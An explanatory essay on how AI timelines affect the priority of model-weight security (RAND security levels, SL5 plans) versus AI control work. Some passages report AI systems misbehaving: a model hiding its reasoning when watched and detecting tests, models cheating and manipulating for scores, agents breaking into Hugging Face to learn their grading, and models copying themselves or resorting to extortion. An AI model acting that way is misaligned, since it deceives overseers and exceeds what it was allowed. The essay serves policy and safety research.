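# How AI timelines affect the priority of security work and control work

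## What security work and control work protect against

Security work and control work both aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Security work protects AI models, code and facilities against outsiders or employees who would steal, sabotage or misuse them. Control work limits the harm that an AI system could do if it were working against its developer. AI companies and their funders have limited money and specialists to divide between the two, and people in the field disagree about which deserves more. Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI systems will be able to do AI research without human help, and what defenders can build before then.

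### Weights and misalignment

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using huge quantities of data, and they store what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 specialists from industry and government. Weights are worth guarding largely because they cost far more to produce than to run. Producing them takes data, research expertise and enormous computing power, and the reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, a thief needs to know the model's structure, which can perhaps be worked out from the weights, and needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The thief can also use the model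 without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and it can arise without anyone meaning harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, traces it to two faults in training. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing in a way that fits another goal equally well, so that the model behaves properly in training but differently in new circumstances. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model that writes software earns a reward whenever its code goes live. It acquires the goal of getting code accepted, which is close to the goal of writing good code, and the difference shows once the developers give the model more permissions and review its work less.

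Shah and colleagues could not say with any confidence how likely a serious case is. They thought that models would very likely gain the ability to plan, and that flawed rewards were very common. They judged the remaining step, in which a model develops a harmful long-term goal, to be anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and as of April 2025 they had not observed it. Theft was better documented at that point, since RAND already knew of at least one leading model that had leaked and could not be recovered.

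### Two adversaries

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of advanced AI by who intends harm. In misuse, "the user is an adversary" who directs the system to do damage that its developer would forbid. In misalignment, "the AI is an adversary" that knowingly does damage against the developer's intent. They set aside two further areas, honest mistakes and failures that arise among many people and systems with no single culprit. They divide the dangers this way, and list separate measures for each, because what stops a hostile person differs a good deal from what stops a hostile model.

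Shah and colleagues list four defences against misuse: security for the weights, so that nobody can steal the model; restrictions that reserve dangerous abilities for vetted users; monitoring for people who try to get around those restrictions; and training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is alignment research, a separate field from control, in which developers try to train a model that has the intended goals. The second, in case that training fails, is to restrict and monitor the model, using access control, logs, audits and a confined environment to work in (a sandbox). Shah and colleagues call this second line "AI control". They took the approach from computer security, where defenders have long had to plan for employees the firm cannot trust, and they treat the model as an "untrusted insider".

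Control work does not depend on knowing whether a given model is misaligned. To test the restrictions on a model, a team trains or instructs it to attempt a stand-in for real damage and sees how far it gets. If it fails, the developer has an argument for using the model that holds even if its goals are bad. That argument weakens as models become more capable relative to their supervisors. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, says in the talk *Security* that nobody can contain a system far beyond human intelligence forever, though strong containment can give people time to find something better.

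Some cases belong to both lists. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that might recruit a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights. They would mostly handle such cases by combining the measures from each side, and they leave open whether these cases also need measures of their own.

### Five classes of attacker

Human attackers differ enormously in their resources, so calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the kind of attacker. RAND therefore defined five classes of attack according to the operation's staff, duration and budget. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND sequel, uses the same classes unchanged. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes, so a system at SL3 can probably stop attacks of the third class or weaker.

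| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Duration | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
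| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of targets |

The classes describe operations, and one state can mount several kinds. The leading cyber powers can each run fourth-class operations more than 100 times a year, but they keep the fifth class for the few targets that matter most to them. Whether a company needs SL5 therefore depends partly on whether its models would be among those targets. Insiders are in the third class with criminal syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and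 skill than a syndicate but starts with access. A company that stops at SL2 has not planned for threats from its own staff.

Each security level adds to the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and logs every sensitive interaction with them. At SL3, authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the company adds a programme against insider threats. For SL5, which is meant to stop the strongest attackers, RAND proposed completely isolated networks and purpose-built hardware. RAND says a system at one of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the strongest attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years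 to put in place.

All of this rests on expert judgement. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about what weak attackers can do but much less about what states can do, so the top of the scale, where most of the money would go, is also the least certain. The scale also covers less than its name suggests, because RAND built it around theft of the weights and left tampering with a model out of the study. A high level therefore doesn't guarantee protection against sabotage.

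### Which work answers which threat

Like model weights, research secrets are worth stealing. These are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write about these secrets, cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

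Secrets are also harder to guard. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which a secret might leak. They set separate security levels for secrets, so a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its techniques. One route requires no thief, because an internal AI assistant with wide access to the company's code may pass restricted information to an employee who is not authorized to see it.

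Sabotage is deliberate tampering with a model, its training data or its safeguards by a person or a state. Thiergart expects the temptation to commit sabotage to grow steeply as AI takes over AI research, because a developer that loses ground then may never recover it. She concedes that nobody knows whether recovery would take days, weeks or months. Sabotage is also hard to classify when security and control work are divided by adversary, because a person does the tampering but the resulting model may behave just as a misaligned one would.

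Security work and control work mostly protect against the six threats below. Where both columns have an entry, one kind of work usually provides most of the protection.

| Threat | Adversary | What security work does | What control work does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Outsiders, or insiders who help them | Main defence: few copies, few people with access, guarded interfaces | Little, unless a model assists the thief |
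| Theft of research secrets | Outsiders, bribed or careless staff | Main defence: divides knowledge among teams, vets and trains staff | Limits what internal AI tools can read and pass on |
| Sabotage | A state, a rival or an insider | Main defence: protects data, code and weights against tampering | Limits the harm a tampered model can do |
| Insider misuse | An employee with access to the model | Main defence: narrow permissions, approval by a second person, logs | May catch harmful actions by the model, whoever ordered them |
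| A model copying itself out | The model, perhaps with human help | Barriers around the weights | Limits on the model's access, monitoring of its actions |
| A model acting harmfully inside the company | The model | Helps through general permissions and logs | Main defence: confinement, monitoring, review of what the model does |

Isolation, access limits and logging appear on both sides, and some measures work the same way whoever the adversary is. RAND proposed physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, and one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Through a connection capped at a million bits per second it needs 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days, and it needs 93 days whether a spy or the model itself began the transfer. (A research secret of a few lines would pass through the same connection in under a second.)

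Other measures that security and control share differ considerably depending on the adversary. Defences against outsiders work by keeping them out, but a model is already inside and has permissions because it needs them for its work. Logs kept to guard against theft show who accessed the weights, while logs kept for control show what the model did with its permissions. The control logs may be too long for any human team to read, so Shah and colleagues would have other AI systems do much of the monitoring. They also expect that developers can restrict AI systems' access more tightly than employees', because each AI system will probably have a more specialised job and can be denied any access that job does not require.

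Many measures serve only security or only control, such as background checks on new staff for security and tests of whether monitors would catch a misbehaving model for control. But developers can design isolation, access limits and logging to protect against human attackers, misaligned models, or both. Thiergart's task force, which wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5, counts the models among the insiders that its personnel security must cover.

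### Dates, speeds and the value of effort

A timeline here means the time from now until AI can fully automate AI research. People also date other milestones. Shah and colleagues, for example, plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, uses full automation of AI research and compares three dates for it: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

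Pace, meaning how fast capabilities grow in a given period, is separate from the date. The date determines what defenders can finish beforehand. A protection that takes three years to build, begun in October 2026, is ready in October 2029, which is early if the date is 2035 but far too late if it is 2027. Pace determines how long the protection stays adequate and how long people have to notice that something is wrong. If a year's worth of progress starts to arrive every month, a team that needs three months to test a new safeguard falls behind, even after many years of slower progress.

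Shah and colleagues therefore make separate assumptions about when powerful AI may arrive and about how progress may accelerate. Their assumption about acceleration is that AI that does research could produce more and better AI, which does more research, until very little calendar time remains for reacting to problems. Forethought expects date and pace to be somewhat linked, with slower growth after automation if automation comes late. If each improvement is hard to find, automation arrives later and progress after it is slower. The fastest feedback loop, in which AI improves software, is also probably the one that developers can automate earliest. This is only a tendency, so powerful AI could still arrive late after a sudden acceleration, or arrive early and then improve gradually.

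Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the good that a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be the true one. The expected value of that effort is its leverage in each scenario multiplied by the scenario's probability, added up across all scenarios. For example, a project that would do 10 units of good on a short timeline with a 20 per cent chance, and 2 units on a long timeline with an 80 per cent chance, has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. More than half of that value comes from the short timeline, even though it is less likely.

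Someone who doubts that automation is near may still have good reason to prepare for it, and two people who agree on every probability may fund different work because they disagree about leverage. It is an open question how the leverage of security work and of control work each changes with the time left before AI can automate AI research, and whether it changes enough to decide which should get the next dollar or engineer.

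## The case that short timelines favour control and long timelines favour security

Timelines may affect priorities by determining which threats have had time to mature when powerful AI arrives. A specialist in vulnerability research and critical infrastructure makes this argument in a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The post concerns the time left before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), which is a looser milestone than the full automation of AI research. The specialist suspects that more time before AGI would partly change where the risk comes from, although people often assume that it would lower the risk. Developers and alignment researchers would have longer to fix accidental misalignment, but hostile states and groups would also have longer to learn how to tamper with AI systems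 and exploit them. Control work would then matter most if AGI is near, and security work would matter more if it is further off.

### Failures and fixes

As models become more capable, they go wrong in new ways. The author's examples include models that copy themselves, misrepresent things or resort to extortion. If these failures appear faster than developers can fix them, they accumulate, and a misaligned AGI becomes quite plausible. If developers keep up, accidental misalignment may stay contained, and attackers who have had the same time to practise become the main danger.

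The author thinks a shortage of people is holding back fixes, and cites the acceptance rate at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which fell by about 11 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. The drop suggests that more people want to enter the field than it can train, but it doesn't measure how quickly people make fixes.

The post works through three scenarios.

| Time to AGI | Failures against fixes | Main threat | Recommended projects |
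|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Failures appear faster | Accidental misalignment, with some theft of weights | Containment and control, incident response, offline backups, sandboxes that treat capable agents as hostile |
| 12 months | Roughly equal | Rare failures that remain unfixed, and growing political interference | Control combined with interpretability, a second person's approval for dangerous abilities, detection and removal of poisoning |
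| 24 months or more | Fixes keep up or pull ahead | Well-funded attackers who sabotage or steal models | Defences against distillation, secure supply chains for hardware and software, training for more defenders |

(Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Poisoning is tampering that gives a model harmful behaviour, and distillation is training a copy on a model's answers.)

In the six-month scenario, AI is improving itself so quickly that nobody has time to test it properly. The author would assume that something has already gone wrong and concentrate on limiting the damage. For example, the offline backups guard against a later model corrupting its predecessors and using them for extortion. Attackers in RAND's top two classes might steal weights for economic reasons, but the author doubts they would tamper with a model's goals, because they would lack the expertise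 and the time to experiment.

By 24 months they have had that time. The author imagines a small country or religious movement altering the values of an AGI involved in government, so that it favours treaties that benefit the group. Attackers and defenders would settle into a long exchange of exploits and patches, much as they have in conventional computer security.

All three scenarios are short by most standards. Twenty-four months from October 2026 is October 2028, while the timelines that Forethought compares run to 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the post, the extra time comes from AI companies gaining ways to verify what their rivals are doing and trusting each other enough to slow down. The same reasoning might apply if AGI took until 2035 because it was hard to build, but the author doesn't argue that case.

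The author presents this argument as intuition rather than a formal forecast, and expects real events to mix the scenarios. Three kinds of evidence would be reasons to revise it. If failures didn't multiply as capabilities grew, there might be a period in which misalignment and attackers were both minor problems. If attackers could not exploit advanced models even given plenty of time, security would matter less on long timelines, although the author thinks the history of computer security suggests otherwise, since an attacker needs only one flaw. And if alignment could not fix some failures, developers would need heavy control for a long period while attackers caught up, which the author considers the worst case. The claim that control matters less on longer timelines therefore depends on alignment research succeeding.

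### An example with 72 failures

Invented numbers can illustrate the post's argument. Suppose 72 failures appear on the way to AGI, spread evenly over the time available, and developers fix 6 a month. They need 12 months to fix all 72. If AGI arrives in 6 months, they will have fixed 36, and the other 36 will remain. If it arrives in 24 months, they will have had time to fix 144, twice as many as they need to.

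If half of the failures instead appear in the last two months, developers on the 24-month timeline easily fix the first 36, which arrive over 22 months. Another 36 then arrive in two months, and developers fix 12 of them, leaving 24.

| Time to AGI | Left over if failures arrive evenly | Left over if half arrive in the last two months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36 | 36 |
| 12 months | 0 | 24 |
| 24 months | 0, with capacity for 72 more | 24 |

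With the late burst, going from 12 months to 24 gains nothing, because every timeline of 8 months or longer ends with the same 24 failures. Six months is enough to clear the first 36, and the last two months are always too short for the rest. The argument therefore depends more on the pace of AI progress than on the date AGI arrives. If AGI is distant but arrives in a rush, developers would need control work about as much as if it were near.

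The quiet months could still help if developers used them to get faster at fixing failures. On the 24-month timeline they have capacity for 132 fixes before the burst and need only 36. If they put the spare effort into better tools and reached 18 fixes a month for the final two months, they would fix everything. Whether that is possible depends on how much they can prepare for failures they haven't yet seen.

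We would expect a late burst if AI speeds up AI research. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard methods for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two for this reason (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also notes that a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, which is a reason to doubt that every fix is real. If 2 of the 6 monthly fixes only hide the problem, developers really fix 4 failures a month, and clearing them all takes 18 months even if they are evenly spread. At 12 months, 24 would remain, but developers would believe they had fixed them all.

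The example also assumes that the rate of fixing holds steady, which may be too optimistic. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats oversight as a race in which people need help from AI systems to supervise other AI systems. They get honest help only while they can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour. If they fall behind, they lose that help and fall further behind. In the 72-failure example, a month's lost work always means six fewer fixes. If EleutherAI is right about the feedback, a month lost at the wrong moment could mean far fewer, which is a reason to have control measures working before any burst, however distant AGI may be.

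### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

The best support for putting control first on a short timeline comes from *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn asks what a company should do if it expected AI to be able to replace a top researcher by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He assumes no major breakthroughs in alignment or interpretability, so developers would have to rely on better versions of their existing tools, such as tests, monitoring, control and basic alignment training.

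That assumption favours control work, which developers can mostly assemble from existing parts. Hobbhahn wants AI companies to do the kind of work that Redwood Research, which pioneered control, had been doing, but a hundred times more of it and on their most advanced systems. He puts fundamental research in a second, less urgent layer because waiting for its results would be too risky. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* counters that AI systems may later be able to finish research that people have only begun, so partial progress is worth making even in the last months. But this argument is mainly about theoretical subjects such as decision theory, and much less about control.

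Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text is understandable and reflects the model's real reasons, Hobbhahn would make close monitoring the main defence and control the backup. Otherwise, he would make control the main defence.

Recent evidence strengthens the case for control. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of Astra, a new OpenAI model. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. By Hobbhahn's rule, developers of such a model should rely more on control. But the same evidence casts some doubt on his starting point, because monitoring and behavioural tests are two of the existing tools he hoped to improve, and developers also use tests to check whether control is working.

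Hobbhahn's first layer includes security too. He sets two minimum goals. The first is to secure model weights at RAND's SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. The second is that the first AI to greatly speed up research isn't successfully scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. He argues that without secure weights, most alignment work loses much of its value, because nobody can make a thief use it. He thinks a company probably couldn't do everything SL5 requires within two or three years, so he concludes that it should choose the most important measures. On a short timeline, he would cut back on slow science, not security.

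A critic replied that Hobbhahn had overstated how essential each item was, and that things might turn out well without SL4, if only by luck. Hobbhahn accepted this and said that leaving items out would mean taking more risk than humanity should, which is a weaker claim than near-certain catastrophe. If security and control each reduce the risk by some amount, it makes sense to ask which reduces it more per dollar, but Hobbhahn doesn't estimate that. He says he isn't an expert in security, and he mostly adopts RAND's recommendations.

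Another reply pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan leaves most of the work to companies. Governments might react sooner than he assumes, and a plan built around them could include major improvements in security. His default scenario already has the American government and military protecting the leading project. How much security anyone can achieve on a short timeline therefore depends partly on whether a government helps.

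### Theft, sabotage and overlapping projects

The LessWrong author expects attempts at theft even with six months to go, so the advice to put control first depends on the claim that six months of security work would achieve little against the attackers. That is plausible for the highest level of protection, since RAND thought in 2024 that the missing measures might take about five years. But five years is also longer than the post's 24-month timeline, so if only that level of protection counted, security would be a poor use of effort in all three scenarios. Partial protection is surely useful against weaker attackers, and some of it is useful in the first six months as well.

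The author's doubts about early sabotage are convincing for the subtlest kind. Giving a model a hidden loyalty that survives training and testing would probably take a lot of practice. Corrupting training data to make a model worse takes less practice, and destroying files takes less still. *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), a personal essay by a member of Apollo Research, includes the heading "Sabotage is sufficient for catastrophe". A state that has studied AI companies for years would also have that experience to draw on even in a six-month timeline, and it has a strong motive to act if a rival is about to pull ahead.

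It is also unclear how much of the post's advice for the shortest timeline counts as control. Offline backups and incident response are ordinary security engineering, and so is the advice to assume that an intruder is already inside. The sandboxes could count as either security or control. The project that looks most like control research, which combines control with interpretability, appears in the 12-month scenario. The advice for the shortest timeline is therefore largely for security engineers to treat the model as a possible attacker.

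*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) goes further and describes control as security for AI agents. It discusses an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents, during a test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Many security practitioners blamed a lack of basic precautions. The essay agrees that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but argues that more capable agents will require methods that don't exist yet.

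This overlap weakens the post as advice about budgets. A company that followed it with six months left might hire many of the same engineers that a security team would want. The post is stronger as advice about adversaries, which is that a company should worry first about the model already inside it, and increasingly about people as they gain time to prepare. But the author ranks the threats without estimating how much of each a given amount of work would remove, and a funder needs both the ranking and the estimates.

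### Whether control addresses the main risk

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks control deserves little priority even on the timelines that should suit it best. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) divides AI development into two stages. Early transformative AI is roughly as capable as a person and can speed up research. Superintelligence comes later and is far more capable than any person. Control work mostly aims to stop a scheming AI from doing serious damage in the early stage. Its proponents think AI companies can do this without fundamental breakthroughs, and they hope to use the controlled AI to work on the harder problems that follow.

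Wentworth thinks most of the danger lies in those later problems. He says many researchers estimate the risk of disaster at 2 to 20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully, and he finds the range sensible for that one risk. In the story he considers most typical, the early AI isn't scheming. A company asks it how to align superintelligence, and it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the answer by building a superintelligence, so the company believes it has a solution, goes ahead, and discovers the error too late. Measures against deliberate sabotage would not prevent this failure.

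The objection is strongest when timelines are short. One commenter observed that if early AI and superintelligence are both close, people have little time to solve alignment themselves. They would need AI systems to come up with new research ideas, the kind of work in which slop is hardest to detect. If they had decades, people could do more of that research on their own.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, called the post a reasonable account of control's limitations but didn't think it justified giving control less than about 20% of safety research. He thought that stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale would clearly help in most possible futures. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AI systems as part of control, though he conceded that researchers had so far concentrated on preventing disasters. He hadn't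 worked out a detailed estimate of control's importance, partly because that would require forecasting so much about how powerful AI will develop.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had argued for his own central assumption. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. One of Wentworth's reasons was that simply reading a model's reasoning might still work well enough at that stage. The tests of Astra weaken that reason, at least for one model. Christiano's description of models that cheat and manipulate people to get high scores fits both views, because such models could produce the convincing but worthless research that worries Wentworth as well as the deliberate deception that worries Shlegeris.

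Other replies challenged the two-stage picture. Some defenders of control want a controlled AI to help build successors that are at least as trustworthy as people, rather than solve the alignment of superintelligence itself. They consider this a much easier task, and would leave the remaining work to those successors. Others thought control might catch a model doing something alarming, which might persuade people to slow down. But one commenter worried that if control prevents small disasters, people may never become alarmed enough to prevent a large one.

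One commenter applied invented numbers to Wentworth's model, giving the early stage a 10% risk of catastrophe and the later stage a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both stages is then 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on control halves the early risk to 5%, which raises overall survival to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%. Spending the same amount on alignment instead lowers the later risk to 98%, which raises overall survival to 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. The commenter concluded that control and alignment both deserve billions and that the model is not an argument against control.

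For a funder with only one billion dollars to spend, though, the numbers support Wentworth. Spending it on alignment adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival, while spending it on control adds 0.05. Even if a short timeline made alignment money only a tenth as effective, it would still add 0.09 points, more than control. This result depends on the extreme starting risks and on the assumption that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of survival at either stage. Under that assumption, the first billion always does more good at the riskier stage, so someone who thought the early stage was more dangerous would fund control first.

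Another commenter accepted that control might be five or ten times less important than dealing with slop, but thought people might have to solve both to survive. This is consistent with the multiplication, since a failure at either stage is fatal. But where the next dollar should go also depends on how much risk it would remove.

Wentworth compares control with alignment research and leaves security out. A funder who agreed with him would have a reason to cut control but no direct reason to spend the savings on security, since security doesn't make an AI's research more reliable either. Security is useful at both of his stages, because a thief could steal a superintelligence as well as an early model, but control's own proponents don't expect it to hold a system far more capable than its supervisors.

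## The case for starting security first because it takes longest to build

The strongest security takes years to build, so a company that wants it in 2029 may have to begin in 2026. Someone who agrees that misaligned models will become a danger sooner than hostile states could therefore still want to start on the defences against states first.

### Why SL5 cannot be added late

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for stopping attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues run the SL5 Task Force, the industry group mentioned earlier, and consulted security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft covers only measures that need years of planning, because "preserving optionality for SL5 by 2028/2029 requires starting now". It is mainly meant for a company close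 to fully automating AI research. The paper notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, which leaves little or no time to spare.

The requirements for buildings draw on American government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking out. Builders should install as much of the shielding as they can during the original construction. The most protected area, where the weights are in use, has to fit on one site, and any large transfer to another site has to travel on encrypted disks. This may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. A company that has already spread its chips across several regions probably couldn't solve that problem with better software.

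IAPS, the think tank that published *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, argues more generally that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that some can't be added later. Data-centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. Each year of delay on security therefore adds buildings that someone would later have to rebuild or do without.

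Security features in chips have a stricter deadline because designers have to include them before the design goes to the factory. A buyer who asks for changes after that has to wait for a later chip. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt the weights only internally and keep the surrounding computer from reading them, even if an attacker controls it. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, part of this protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

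Clearing staff takes time as well. Under the draft, a company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people cleared to the highest level may enter the protected zones without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The company would need enough of these people to run a data centre before it could open one. Private employers can't investigate applicants the way a government can. Thiergart and colleagues think adequate vetting may require classified contracts, information from government agencies or new laws, and a company can't set the timetable for any of those.

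Suppliers and their subcontractors need checking too. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI research group Palisade Research, says China obtained many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure firms that worked on it and using that access to reach others.

One requirement has no reliable schedule. Data from outside can carry hidden attacks on a model, and nobody yet knows how to reliably detect those from a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area, screening it there and funding research into better detection. They say that fully meeting the threat will take breakthroughs, which may not come. A company that starts today could therefore have the buildings, chips and staff in 2029 and still have a serious gap in its security.

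### Preparing the option without switching it on

SL5 would be unpleasant and slow to work under, so the SL5 Task Force treats being able to adopt it as a separate goal from adopting it. Its mission, as stated on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is to let American AI companies activate SL5 "within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". The 2026 draft standard also sets an upper limit of six months. The Task Force expects that, on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

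Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, wants the American government to pay for much of the preparation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that the country would still be years away from being able to protect AI from hostile states, even if national security depended on it tomorrow. The proposed sprint would last two to three years and cover software, hardware, staff, facilities and shared services such as threat intelligence. Nevo argues that developing these tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since companies or agencies could leave some of them unused until a model became important enough to need them.

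Nevo would build the facilities in stages. After a feasibility study, the government would support small pilot sites that run trained models but don't train large new ones. Engineers would use the pilots to find design faults and train staff. The pilots could also receive a model in an emergency, if its importance became clear only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, much as at the American national laboratories.

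The main benefit of preparing for SL5 early is that a company then needs less warning. If preparation takes 24 months and activation takes another six, a company that has prepared nothing must recognise 30 months ahead that it will need SL5. A company that has finished preparing needs to recognise this only six months ahead, which is a much easier forecast to make.

Six months may still be too long if AI has begun to speed up AI research. If research runs ten times faster, six months of work produces five years of progress at the old rate. The company would need to activate SL5 well before full automation, when the danger may not yet be as obvious as the drawbacks.

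Companies also have weak incentives to prepare on their own. Nevo points out that if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer, and a company that invests heavily in security when its rivals don't may fall behind them. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he says his estimate isn't well calibrated. A charitable funder couldn't pay for that or for a full-scale data centre, but it could pay for the standards, prototypes and feasibility studies that have to come first.

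### How long the build would take

Published estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from about one year to about five. The five-year figure is the RAND (2024) estimate cited above, as reported by the trade publication SecurityWeek. Ladish took the same figure from RAND's earlier interim report and said he didn't know enough to judge it. Both repeat RAND's estimate, so they shouldn't count as independent support for it.

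The short figure comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expects a leading American company to need about 12 months to raise the security of its model weights from the third level to the fifth. In the scenario, China steals the company's best model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and makes security a top priority, while AI systems are becoming better than people at cybersecurity.

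| Source | What the time covers | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, as reported by SecurityWeek | Putting the missing measures in place | Up to 5 years from 2024 | Specialised hardware and isolated networks still need development |
| Ladish | Research and development for SL5 | Up to 5 years | Borrowed from RAND's interim report; government involvement needed |
| Nevo | A national sprint to create the option | 2 to 3 years | Several government agencies take part |
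| Thiergart and colleagues | Having the option of SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, then up to 6 months to activate it | Work on the slow parts starts now |
| Dean | Moving from the third level to the fifth, for weights only | About 12 months | Top-priority government effort and highly capable AI labour |

The estimates differ partly because they have different starting points and goals. Dean's 12 months begin once a company has reached the third level, which he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had not done in December 2024. For him, a company reaches the fifth level when it has a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority state operation from stealing its weights within two months. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage. Dean expects protecting secrets to take longer, until 2028, because at least one spy might remain even among 200 closely watched employees.

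Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops. They broadly agreed that companies would probably need government help to implement SL5. They agreed somewhat less that it would take top-priority help and more than six months. The polls support Dean's view that SL5 needs an extraordinary effort, but they offer little support for 12 months in particular, because a respondent who expected the work to take five years would also have said more than six months.

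AI labour would shorten some parts of the work more than others. AI systems could rewrite vulnerable software and watch networks for intruders around the clock. They seem less able to get a redesigned chip through a factory in a few months, or persuade a legislature to change the law on vetting. Dean relies partly on emergency measures that need less new equipment, such as cutting how many people have access, moving researchers and disconnecting networks. Those measures would go faster if secure buildings and chips already existed, so Dean's estimate is also a reason to prepare early.

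Even if Dean is right about the 12 months, the protection arrives after the theft. By December 2027 in the scenario, the company's best model can speed up AI research a thousandfold. A crash programme that begins when the danger is undeniable could therefore deliver the planned security too late.

### A faster route for finished models

A company might get some of the benefit sooner by protecting only models it has finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites for inference (running a trained model to get answers from it). Engineers would divide each site into strictly separated parts and connect them with links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. They would keep the critical components as simple as possible and use mathematical proofs to check that they behave as intended.

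RAND says organisations could build these sites today with proven technology, although in 2024 it said SL5 was not yet possible. Its view probably changed largely because the task is narrower. Each site has limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also urges organisations to begin detailed designs and prototypes, so a working site would still take time.

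The design fits poorly with automated AI research, which involves training new models and running experiments with software that changes constantly. It would also protect a model only if every copy were inside the secure site, since a spy could take the weights from an ordinary training centre before the move. A government could still use such sites to run a few especially dangerous or valuable models, and engineers could learn from the sites before building anything larger.

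### What a year's delay costs

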